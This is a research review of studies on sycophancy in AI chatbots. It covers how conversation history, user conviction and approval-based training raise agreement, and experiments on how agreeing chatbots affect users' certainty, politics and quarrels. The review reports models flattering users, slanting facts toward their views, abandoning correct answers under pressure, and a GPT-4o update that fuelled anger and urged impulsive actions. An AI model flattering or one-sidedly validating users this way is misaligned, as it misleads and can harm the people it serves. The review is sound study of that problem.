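*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study at MIT and Penn State, added text unrelated to the user to separate the effect of a user's words from the effect of giving the model a lot of text. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then put new questions to several models, with and without each student's history.

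The study measured two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy was excessive approval in personal advice. The ten test cases came from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had decided that all ten posters had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint at a fault. Perspective sycophancy was the slanting of political explanations towards a student's own views, as judged by that student.

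The table gives the share of advice that was sycophantic when the model had no conversation history. It also gives the estimated change, in percentage points, when the model received the student's real conversations, a short profile drawn from them, or unrelated conversations of the same length.

| Model | No history | Real conversations | Profile | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 | +9 |
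| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 | none reported |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant | none reported |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant | +15 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 | +5 |

For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, unrelated text had about the same effect as the student's own conversations, so most of that increase can't be a response to anything the student believed. In the MIT News article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's suggestion that length may sometimes matter more than content. But the experiment compared some history with none and didn't vary the length. The profile, which condenses the whole history, had by far the largest effect in three of the five models. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, caused this larger effect.

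Adding the conversations brought political explanations closer to students' views only where the model could infer those views; there was no such shift on average. Students rated explanations from a model that inferred their politics very accurately about a quarter to half a point closer to their views, on a four-point scale, than those from a model that could infer nothing. Viewpoint is the more relevant measure for the feedback loop, because here the reply depends on the content of the user's opinion. The study tested it in only two models, with real conversations and no profiles.

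Commercial memory features may work differently from the profiles in this study. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems, which store snippets from past conversations and insert them into new ones. It too concluded that these systems may increase sycophancy.

Studies disagree about whether longer exchanges make models more sycophantic. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave sycophantic answers to medical questions in 6.99 per cent of multi-turn trials and 2.53 per cent of single-turn ones, and the multi-turn rate was higher for four of the five models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found more sycophancy when a user gave a wrong opinion over several rounds, in all three models tested. But *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which examined the written reasoning of models that interpret images, found that multi-turn pressure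 increased sycophancy on one set of questions and reduced it on the rest. For one model, Grok-4.2-Reasoning, the odds of sycophantic reasoning were about 40 times higher in a single turn than over several.

Even when repeated pushing has a larger total effect, each push need not have more effect than the last. Naveed and Fain repeatedly challenged a version of GPT-5.4-mini that they had told to put agreement first. On 86 per cent of 3,160 questions, it first changed its answer at the first or second opportunity.

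### Agreement and the strength of the user's conviction

The closest test of the third step is *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers took 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe...") and a conviction ("I am convinced..."). They gave these to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models scored the answers from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

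Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Every kind of assertion scored higher, by 24 per cent of the scale on average, and among assertions the scores rose with the certainty of the wording. Most of that rise came between plain statements and beliefs, where the wording first attributed the claim to someone. On the scale of the statistical model, the estimates were −0.14 for a plain statement, 0.72 for a belief and 0.82 for a conviction. Going from a statement to a belief more than doubled the odds of a higher score, while going from a belief to a conviction raised them by about a tenth.

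Parikh found that 106 models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, right?" 41 per cent of the time, but with the less confident "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 68 per cent of the time. Part of the gap may arise because models read the second sentence as asking whether Luna might be better, which is easy to affirm. Newer models also react against "right?" in particular. Compared with a neutral question, it lowered agreement by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5, but slightly raised it in their early predecessors. Parikh argues that these models respond to the phrase rather than to the user's wish for approval, because those that resist "right?" still agree when the user states the same preference outright.

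In these studies, assistants agree with users as soon as they state a view, and stronger wording increases that agreement modestly at most. The results don't show that agreement grows as a person becomes more convinced, because the researchers wrote the mild and strong statements themselves rather than following users whose views changed. Having a user repeat an opinion for several rounds is not a good substitute, since the user can repeat it without becoming any surer. *SPINE* (2026), which tests conversations of up to 25 turns, notes that little work has examined how models behave under longer pressure that adapts to their replies.

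None of these studies compares the strength of a reply with the strength of the opinion it answers, so an assistant could score badly on every test described here without ever going further than its user. Fu and colleagues come nearest by scoring how far each commentary leaned, but they didn't place the user's own opinion on the same scale. This gap matters more for the anchored model, where a spiral requires the assistant to go further than the user, than for Chandra's model, where constant agreement is enough.

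### How training on approval rewards agreement

Sharma and colleagues also reported evidence on the cause of sycophancy. Naveed and Fain summarize it as showing that people's recorded preferences between answers can favour the one that agrees with the user, even when it is no more truthful. In the formula of Shapira and colleagues, training amplifies this bias.

Some of this is visible in open models, whose developers publish a version after each stage of training. Parikh tested one of these, OLMo 3.1 32B. A stated preference raised the model's agreement by 19 points before it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and by 42 points afterwards. Screening the training data for flattery may not prevent such an increase. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that became more likely to abandon correct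 answers under pressure, even though an audit of its training pairs found no overt case of such behaviour. The effect depended on how sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was compared with the model that wrote the rejected ones.

In the best-known failure, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update made several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes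 made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that memory had a broad effect.

User approval also helped the update pass OpenAI's checks, because people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went by the users' reactions. This account is plausible, but it comes from the company responsible, and OpenAI made so many changes at once that outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

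Newer models are generally less sycophantic, and Dubois and colleagues scored GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well below GPT-4o. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison 2026). It found sycophancy in only 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Users are unlikely to meet much outside evidence on those two subjects, so their beliefs may be least anchored where agreement is most common.

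### Whether users reward it

If people preferred more flattery, training on their approval would keep pushing assistants towards it. Naveed and Fain tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user pressed for wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement finished with 82 per cent accuracy. The version with no special instructions finished with 60 per cent, the one instructed to be mildly sycophantic with 45 per cent, and the one instructed to be strongly sycophantic with 9 per cent.

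Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

Users therefore penalized an assistant for being less agreeable than usual but did not reward it for being more flattering. In the formula of Shapira and colleagues, the advantage of agreeing over correcting would fall to zero at about current assistants' level of sycophancy. Training on approval would then keep assistants at that level and discourage them from going below it, but would not keep increasing sycophancy. This inference is tentative because each participant met only one version, whereas reward models learn from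 people who compare two answers side by side. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement.

The same discussions give initial evidence of how users' views change. People changed their rating in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no significant difference between versions of the assistant. Views moved further from neutral in 19 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version, 28 per cent with the ordinary and mildly sycophantic versions, and 26 per cent with the strongly sycophantic one, so making the assistant more sycophantic than the ordinary version did not increase this share. Confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4 per cent with the ordinary one, although the overall test across versions narrowly missed significance after correction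 for multiple comparisons. There was no control condition without a chat.

In a second study, 198 people got feedback from one of the four versions on emails they had written, such as a complaint to a landlord. Their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used, so bland reassurance did little harm to the drafts of people who wanted it, at least on a task this easy.

### The loop through many users

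Users' approval shapes later versions of an assistant, including the versions other people use. Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of this slower loop in 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 people. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, especially on morality, politics and religion. Over about a year, variety on those subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend in variety also turned downwards when a new version of either model replaced the old one, as one would expect if each version returned users' own ideas to them. But when the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, only two of six measures of variety declined significantly.

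They call this early evidence and acknowledge that something else may have changed on the same dates. Variety is also an indirect measure of belief. People may write about a narrower range of ideas because they have learned which tasks a chatbot does well, without becoming more certain of their beliefs.

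## Experiments with chatbots instructed to agree

Assistants tend to side with their users, but this can create a feedback loop only if agreement changes what users think. To test this, researchers have randomly assigned people to a chatbot that agrees with them or to a comparison group. They usually instruct the chatbot to agree, because an ordinary one may not. Experiments on political attitudes, quarrels and a number puzzle all found that people who used the agreeing chatbot ended up more confident than a comparison group. But the comparison groups had very different experiences, and the size of the effect depends heavily on which comparison the researchers chose.

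### Political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in all. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the four groups:

- The sycophantic group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had instructions to validate their perspective.
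- The disagreeable group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had instructions to question their beliefs and raise other points of view.
- The ordinary group discussed gun control with GPT-4o as released.
- The control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

Participants rated how much they agreed with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. The pets group works as a no-chat control because any shift caused by answering the questions twice should also appear in its ratings. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

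*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, relative to the control group, sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and disagreeable ones made them less extreme by 2.28. Certainty rose by 4.04 points with the sycophantic chatbot and fell with the disagreeable one. These shifts are small for any one person. The sycophantic chatbot raised certainty about 1.5 times as much as extremity, although the two scales may not be comparable.

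Iyer describes the result as further entrenchment, but the experiments measured only extremity and certainty, not resistance to contrary evidence.

Rathje and colleagues had expected the ordinary chatbot to make attitudes more extreme too, but according to Iyer, it did not do so significantly. GPT-4o is the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, so a model's reputation for sycophancy is a poor guide to whether it will make anyone's political views more extreme.

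People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants enjoyed that chatbot more and saw it as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable one as highly biased. They seem to have taken agreement as a sign of fairness, which suggests that real users may not resemble the informed user described by Chandra and colleagues, who discounts a chatbot's replies once she notices that they follow her own remarks.

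### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeable chatbot usually both approves of the user's opinion and supplies facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated these two behaviors in their third experiment, which involved 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). Some people talked to a sycophantic chatbot that offered facts, and others to one that only validated the user. The disagreeable chatbot also came in versions with and without facts.

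When the chatbots presented facts, the sycophantic one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did, but Iyer reports no difference between the two when they didn't. People's enjoyment, by contrast, depended on validation. Removing the compliments but keeping the slanted selection of facts would therefore make the chatbot less pleasant without doing much to reduce its effect on attitudes.

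Approval alone should make a preference more extreme in the models of Jiang and colleagues and of Kalimeris and colleagues, but not in the anchored model. If it did so in practice, the chatbot that only validated people should have produced more extreme attitudes than the one that only objected. The third experiment found no sign of this, which favours the view that agreement needs new material to amplify an opinion. The result also counts against the idea that people treat a chatbot's repetition of their own opinion as an independent judgement, at least in a short chat on a subject about which they have already heard many opinions.

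That conclusion needs some caution, because a significant gap with facts and a non-significant gap without them do not show that the two gaps differ. Showing that requires a test of one gap against the other. The gaps are also small. In Iyer's figures, the sycophantic and disagreeable conditions ended only about 5 points apart, so with 1,183 people spread over four chatbots and a control group, the study could have missed an effect of validation of a point or two.

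Politics may also be an unusual case. A chatbot can find published arguments for either side of gun control, but its only information about a user's quarrel with her sister is what she types, although it can still leave things out of its reply.

### Quarrels and apologies

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, human answers endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time. The models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than humans on average across the whole study, and 48 per cent more often in the detailed results for these requests.

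The Decoder, in a caption to the study's chart, places the individual models between 38 and 55 percentage points above the human rate. The models therefore endorsed the user in nearly nine cases out of ten, more than twice as often as people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* misreported the difference as "49 percent more likely", which would put the models at about 58 per cent.

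However, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. For the median model, that left 885 of the 3,027 requests. They applied the same rule to 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models endorsed 47 per cent of the statements on which they gave an explicit verdict, but the median model gave one on only 1,432. At that rate, it would have endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements. A third set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

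Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a single reply, which either affirmed their conduct or agreed with the forum that they were at fault. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

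The table gives the average rating after the sycophantic reply or chat minus the average after the non-sycophantic one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

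All six differences are statistically significant. In the preregistered analysis of the live chat, the estimated effect on conviction is between 0.81 and 1.26 points, and the effect on willingness to repair is between −0.75 and −0.22. Cheng and colleagues found an apology or an admission of fault in 75 per cent of participants' letters to the other person after non-sycophantic replies and 50 per cent after sycophantic ones.

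Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source made a significant difference to these judgements. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected, and participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Leaving out the other person's side seems similar to presenting one-sided facts, although the experiments did not separate the effect of this omission from that of validation.

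The effect on conviction is large compared with the political results. In the live chat, it was about 17 per cent of the scale's full length, whereas results for the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots in the political experiments differed by about 5 points. One possible explanation is that people have less settled views about a private quarrel than about gun control. The choice of conflicts may also explain the difference. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues say they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes situations, partly so that people's beliefs would have room to change.

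These experiments compare a chatbot that agreed with participants to one that disagreed, and participants gave their ratings only after the conversation. Calculating from the published percentages, people in the live chat averaged about 5.2 for conviction after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and about 4.2 after talking to the critical one. If they started at 5.2, the critical chatbot lowered their conviction by a point and the sycophantic one had no effect, whereas if they started at 4.2, the sycophantic chatbot raised it by a point. Only the second case would be amplification, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

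Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral baseline, and explain that participants often read neutral replies as quiet approval. A group that recalled a quarrel and then answered the questions without talking to a chatbot would have avoided this problem.

The live chat was realistic in another respect, because its sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. The researchers had therefore not exaggerated the flattery to get a result. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, by contrast, participants had no earlier opinion for the reply to reinforce.

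### Searching for a hidden rule

Unlike the experiments on opinions about gun control or a family quarrel, the one in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* used a question with an agreed right answer, so it could measure whether agreement keeps people from the truth. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers, a version of a task that the psychologist Wason devised in 1960. Everyone started with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but 2-4-6 invites narrower guesses, such as numbers that go up by two.

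In each of the task's three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their best guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely that guess was to be correct. GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences, following one of five sets of instructions.

| Chatbot | How it behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Took even-number sequences from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
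| Disconfirming | Chose sequences that fitted the true rule but broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction about which sequences to choose | 11.8% | – |
| Confirming | Chose sequences that fitted both the true rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary | Ran the task with no instruction about which sequences to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

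As the Bayesian theory of Batista and Griffiths had predicted, the confirming chatbot raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. Among those who failed to find the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. To raise confidence, the chatbot only had to choose which true examples to present, like the factual sycophant of Chandra and colleagues.

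The evidence on discovery is less clear. Confirming and disconfirming feedback differed by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The ordinary chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one by 8.2 points, but this difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had preregistered. The most striking difference was between the random sequences and all the other conditions.

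A possible reason is that contradicting a guess is not always informative. Suppose someone guesses that the numbers go up by two and the chatbot replies with 2-8-14. That sequence rules out the guess but fits another narrow rule, that the numbers go up in equal steps. A random set of even numbers breaks many such patterns at once. The advantage of random sequences may therefore come as much from their variety as from the absence of agreement.

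Dropout also complicates the comparison. In the random group, 16.1 per cent of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. People baffled by the random sequences may have been the ones who left, which would make those who remained look better at the task than the whole group was. But dropout could not explain the gap in discovery. If about 16 per cent of the random group also left without a final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would fall from 29.5 to about 25 per cent, still more than four times the ordinary chatbot's. Dropout is even less able to explain the fall in confidence, which would still average about 48 points if everyone who left had kept exactly the same confidence.

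Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary chatbot inflated confidence about as much as the confirming one, citing a test for equivalence. The test is too lenient to be strong evidence. It treats two chatbots as equivalent if their effects on confidence differ by less than 11.3 points, but the confirming chatbot's effect was only 9.5 points, so an ordinary chatbot with no effect at all would have been within that margin.

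The 5.4-point gain in confidence with the ordinary chatbot is statistically significant in its own right, but it is unclear whether sycophancy caused it. A chatbot that ignored users' guesses and continued from 2-4-6 might well offer 4-6-8 or 8-10-12, which fit the most tempting guess. Showing that the chatbot was following its users would require checking whether its sequences changed when their guesses did. Participants rated their confidence in whatever rule they had in mind that round, so a rise from the first round to the third also need not mean growing confidence in the same rule.

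Praise alone seems to have done little harm. People who used the agreeable chatbot found the rule about twice as often as those who used the ordinary one, though with around a hundred people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. This fits the political experiments, in which the selection of facts mattered more than validation. But the task took a median of 5.4 minutes and nobody was attached to a rule about even numbers, so it may be a poor guide to beliefs people care about.

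### What the agreeing chatbot is compared with

The measured effect of a sycophantic chatbot depends heavily on what it is compared with. The political experiments included both a disagreeable chatbot and a control group. The sycophantic chatbot appears to raise extremity by about 5 points compared with the disagreeable one, but by only 2.7 points compared with the control group. Nearly half of the larger figure comes from disagreement making people milder. In the rule task, confidence ended 62 points higher with the ordinary chatbot than with random sequences, but the ordinary chatbot's users had gained only 5.4 points. The rest of the gap came from a fall in confidence among people given random sequences.

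*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a more neutral chatbot for comparison. It replied without instructions about which side to take, and a second pass through the model removed any remaining validating language. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered conflicts with other people. After one conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no less inclined to take the other person's perspective.

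This makes it more likely that much of the effect in the quarrel experiments came from the critical chatbot. The evidence is not conclusive, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right or refusing to apologize. And if people read neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, the neutral chatbot would have been mildly sycophantic, and comparing it with the agreeing chatbot would understate the effect of agreement.

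The table shows the results by comparison group. In the rule task, the confirming chatbot represents agreement and the random one represents neutrality, because the random chatbot's sequences did not depend on the participant's guess.

| Outcome for the agreeing chatbot | Against a disagreeing one | Against a neutral one | Against no chat on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political extremity (Rathje and colleagues) | About 5 points higher | – | 2.7 points higher |
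| Conviction of being right, live chat (Cheng and colleagues) | 1.0 higher on a 7-point scale | – | – |
| Confidence in a guess (Batista and Griffiths) | 30 points higher | 66 points higher | – |
| Certainty over three weeks (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Higher | No significant difference | – |

The last column bears most directly on amplification, and it is nearly empty. Its main evidence that an instructed sycophant makes people more extreme than they would otherwise have been comes from the political experiments. By contrast, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which compares chatbot users with a no-chat control across 30 tasks, found no significant widening of the gap between people with opposed leanings, even with a chatbot made more sycophantic than usual.

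The comparison also changes what one can conclude about users' preferences, and so about the slower loop through training. In the live chat, people who used the sycophantic chatbot trusted it more than others trusted the critical one, and were 13 per cent more willing to come back. Because each person used only one chatbot, this might show only that people dislike criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds, in random order and without labels, for three turns each. Of these, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

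Side-by-side choices like these are closer to the data that developers use to train reward models. They suggest that training on approval could favour a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one. But Naveed and Fain's finding that users did not reward extra flattery still suggests that such training would not favour a chatbot that flatters more than today's assistants do.

### From one conversation to many

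Experiments with a single conversation can test whether agreement shifts people's views, but not whether the effect builds up over repeated conversations. The 2.7-point rise in political extremity might have grown with further conversations, or it might have faded by the next day.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the only one of the four experiments that lasted more than one session. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group with no chatbot. For three weeks, people in the chatbot groups had four conversations a week, each of at least seven turns, about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, so that uncritical approval might cause harm.

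Users' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their views than users of the challenging one, but no surer than users of the neutral one. They also did not end up with less intellectual humility or rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person, whereas the political experiments had found inflated self-ratings. In a separate study of single conversations, however, people rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.39 standard deviations higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do.

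This trial is the best evidence so far against steady accumulation, but it tests a rather general version of that idea. Participants picked a topic from a list of 16 at each session, so the chatbot did not necessarily agree with any one belief twelve times. It also had no memory of previous conversations, so it could not return to a user's earlier belief and agree with a stronger version. The trial shows that three weeks of agreement on various topics did not make people more certain in general. The result could be different for someone who discusses the same theory every evening with a chatbot that remembers it.

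Users of the sycophantic chatbot did feel increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). In another of the single-conversation studies, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed their problem enough.

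Friends who disagree help anchor a user's beliefs, so a chatbot that replaced them could strengthen the feedback loop without becoming any more agreeable. The trial found no sign that the sycophantic chatbot had begun to replace friends. Its users spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral chatbot did.

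## Experiments with ordinary chatbots

An ordinary chatbot flatters people less than one instructed to be sycophantic, and it may also tell them things they hadn't thought of. Few experiments have compared people who used an ordinary chatbot with people who had no chat. Rathje and colleagues found that GPT-4o as released did not make political attitudes significantly more extreme. Batista and Griffiths included an ordinary chatbot in their number puzzle experiment, but had no group without a chatbot. The largest comparison is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its ordinary chatbot mostly offered arguments for what people were already inclined to do, yet their choices moved away from those initial leanings.

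### Thirty decisions, each with an initial leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann, two economists at Carnegie Mellon University, recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026. They took the 30 decision tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. Some tasks have a right answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depend on taste or conscience, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the tasks paid real money.

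Each participant did ten tasks in random order. After reading about a task, they pressed one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning, for example "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". For each task, they were then randomly assigned to go straight to the final choice, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. Everyone went through each condition at least three times.

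The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary version was instructed to be friendly and to keep replies to about two sentences, with no instruction about agreeing. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Conversations lasted about three minutes and opened with a ready-made message stating the participant's leaning. Participants edited this message only 14 per cent of the time.

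### How far the chatbot took the user's side

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments across the 30 tasks and noted which choice each one favoured. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read all 10,022 conversations and marked the arguments the chatbot raised. On a sample of conversations, its markings matched those of human readers 79 per cent of the time, and the human readers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time.

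The paper reports that the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, but according to the paper's own regression table, the gap is about half that. The chatbot raised a given argument for the higher option, such as giving more, in 41 per cent of conversations with people who leaned that way and 27 per cent of conversations with people who leaned the other way, a difference of 14 points. For arguments favouring the lower option, the difference is 15 points. The reported 29 is the sum of these two differences. The same correction reduces the 59 points reported for the more sycophantic version to about 29.

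A simpler measure, the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning, avoids the problem. That share was 62 per cent for the ordinary chatbot and 77 per cent for the more sycophantic version. The ordinary chatbot also agreed more than it disagreed, and flattered more than it criticized, in all 30 tasks. It was clearly sycophantic, but less one-sided than the headline number suggests.

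### Choices moved closer together

Polarization here means the gap between the average choices of people who leaned towards the higher option and people who leaned towards the lower one. Because the tasks use different units, Conlon and Schwardmann measure everything in standard deviations of the choices that people made without a chat. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The table shows how each chatbot changed the results relative to no chat.

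| Outcome, in standard deviations | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap between the two sides' confidence that the higher option is right | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a right answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
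| Size of errors, tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 to −0.10, depending on the analysis |

The ordinary chatbot therefore closed about a fifth of the gap, and both sides moved by about the same amount. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was statistically significant in ten of them. Only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a widening of borderline significance. Conlon and Schwardmann found no reliable difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a right answer.

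The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the effect. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so any change of answer meant switching sides, and even random changes would bring the groups closer together. When the researchers replaced those three choices with participants' stated certainty, the narrowing fell to 0.14, which is still far too large to be due to chance.

The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged, and the results are precise enough to rule out a widening of more than about 0.04. The two versions differed only in the instruction to build confidence, so sycophancy pushes choices in the direction that the feedback-loop claim predicts, but at ordinary levels some other effect outweighs this. Raising the share of supporting arguments from 62 to 77 per cent removed most of the moderation. If that trend is linear, polarization would begin at about 80 per cent, though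 this is a rough guess based on only two points.

### How a mostly supportive reply can moderate

Suppose a man has $1,000 to divide between a savings account and a stock fund. He starts from an even split and shifts $50 for each argument he has in mind, toward the option it supports. He has thought of three arguments for the fund and none against it, so he plans to put $650 in it.

He asks a chatbot, which gives him three arguments for the fund and two against. He had already thought of two of the supporting arguments, so they change nothing. The third adds $50, and the two opposing arguments, both new to him, take away $100. He ends at $600, a more moderate position than he started with, even though most of the chatbot's arguments supported his side.

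A more sycophantic chatbot might offer four arguments for the fund and one against. If he already knew three of the four, the two new arguments, one on each side, would cancel out and he would stay at $650. Five supporting arguments and no opposing ones would take him to $750. The effect depends on how many arguments on each side are new to him, and people have usually thought more about the side they lean towards.

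The example assumes that he ignores repeated arguments. If he gave the two familiar arguments their full weight again, the first reply would take him up to $700. With this mix, he becomes more moderate only if a repeated argument counts for less than half as much as a new one. Real participants did become more moderate, which is some evidence against the double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe, at least in a single short chat. The result also points to a possible error in the Bayesian models. Chandra's model treats every fact as new to the user, so replies that favoured her view by 62 to 38 would strengthen it.

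In one of the published transcripts, a participant who could put up to $3 into a shared fund was leaning towards contributing little. The ordinary chatbot called that tempting, but added that if everyone thought the same way, the fund would shrink and they would all end up with less. It also calculated that the participant would make the most money by contributing nothing. The participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning contributed nothing after talking to the more sycophantic version, which praised their instincts.

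Conlon and Schwardmann test several other explanations:

- Flattery might put people off and make them reconsider. In that case the more sycophantic version should have moderated choices more, and it moderated them less.
- People might simply have spent longer thinking. But conversations with the two versions lasted equally long, three minutes on average, and had different effects.
- The chat might have added noise to people's decisions. Noise would not have reduced their errors on questions with a right answer, though as noted it may explain part of the effect in the three two-way choices.

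The remaining explanation is that people learned something. The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it least. This matches the third experiment of Rathje and colleagues, in which one-sided facts seemed to matter and validation alone did not. People who had misunderstood a task at first also moderated more (0.36 compared with 0.19), but that difference could be due to chance.

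In terms of the anchored model, the ordinary chatbot behaved as if k were below 1. Its replies agreed with people in tone, but their content moved people towards less extreme views.

### Surer of a milder choice

People who used the ordinary chatbot made milder choices but were more certain that they had chosen well, whereas those who worry about agreeable assistants usually assume that positions become more extreme as confidence grows. Some of the added certainty was justified, since users' errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations on the tasks with a right answer.

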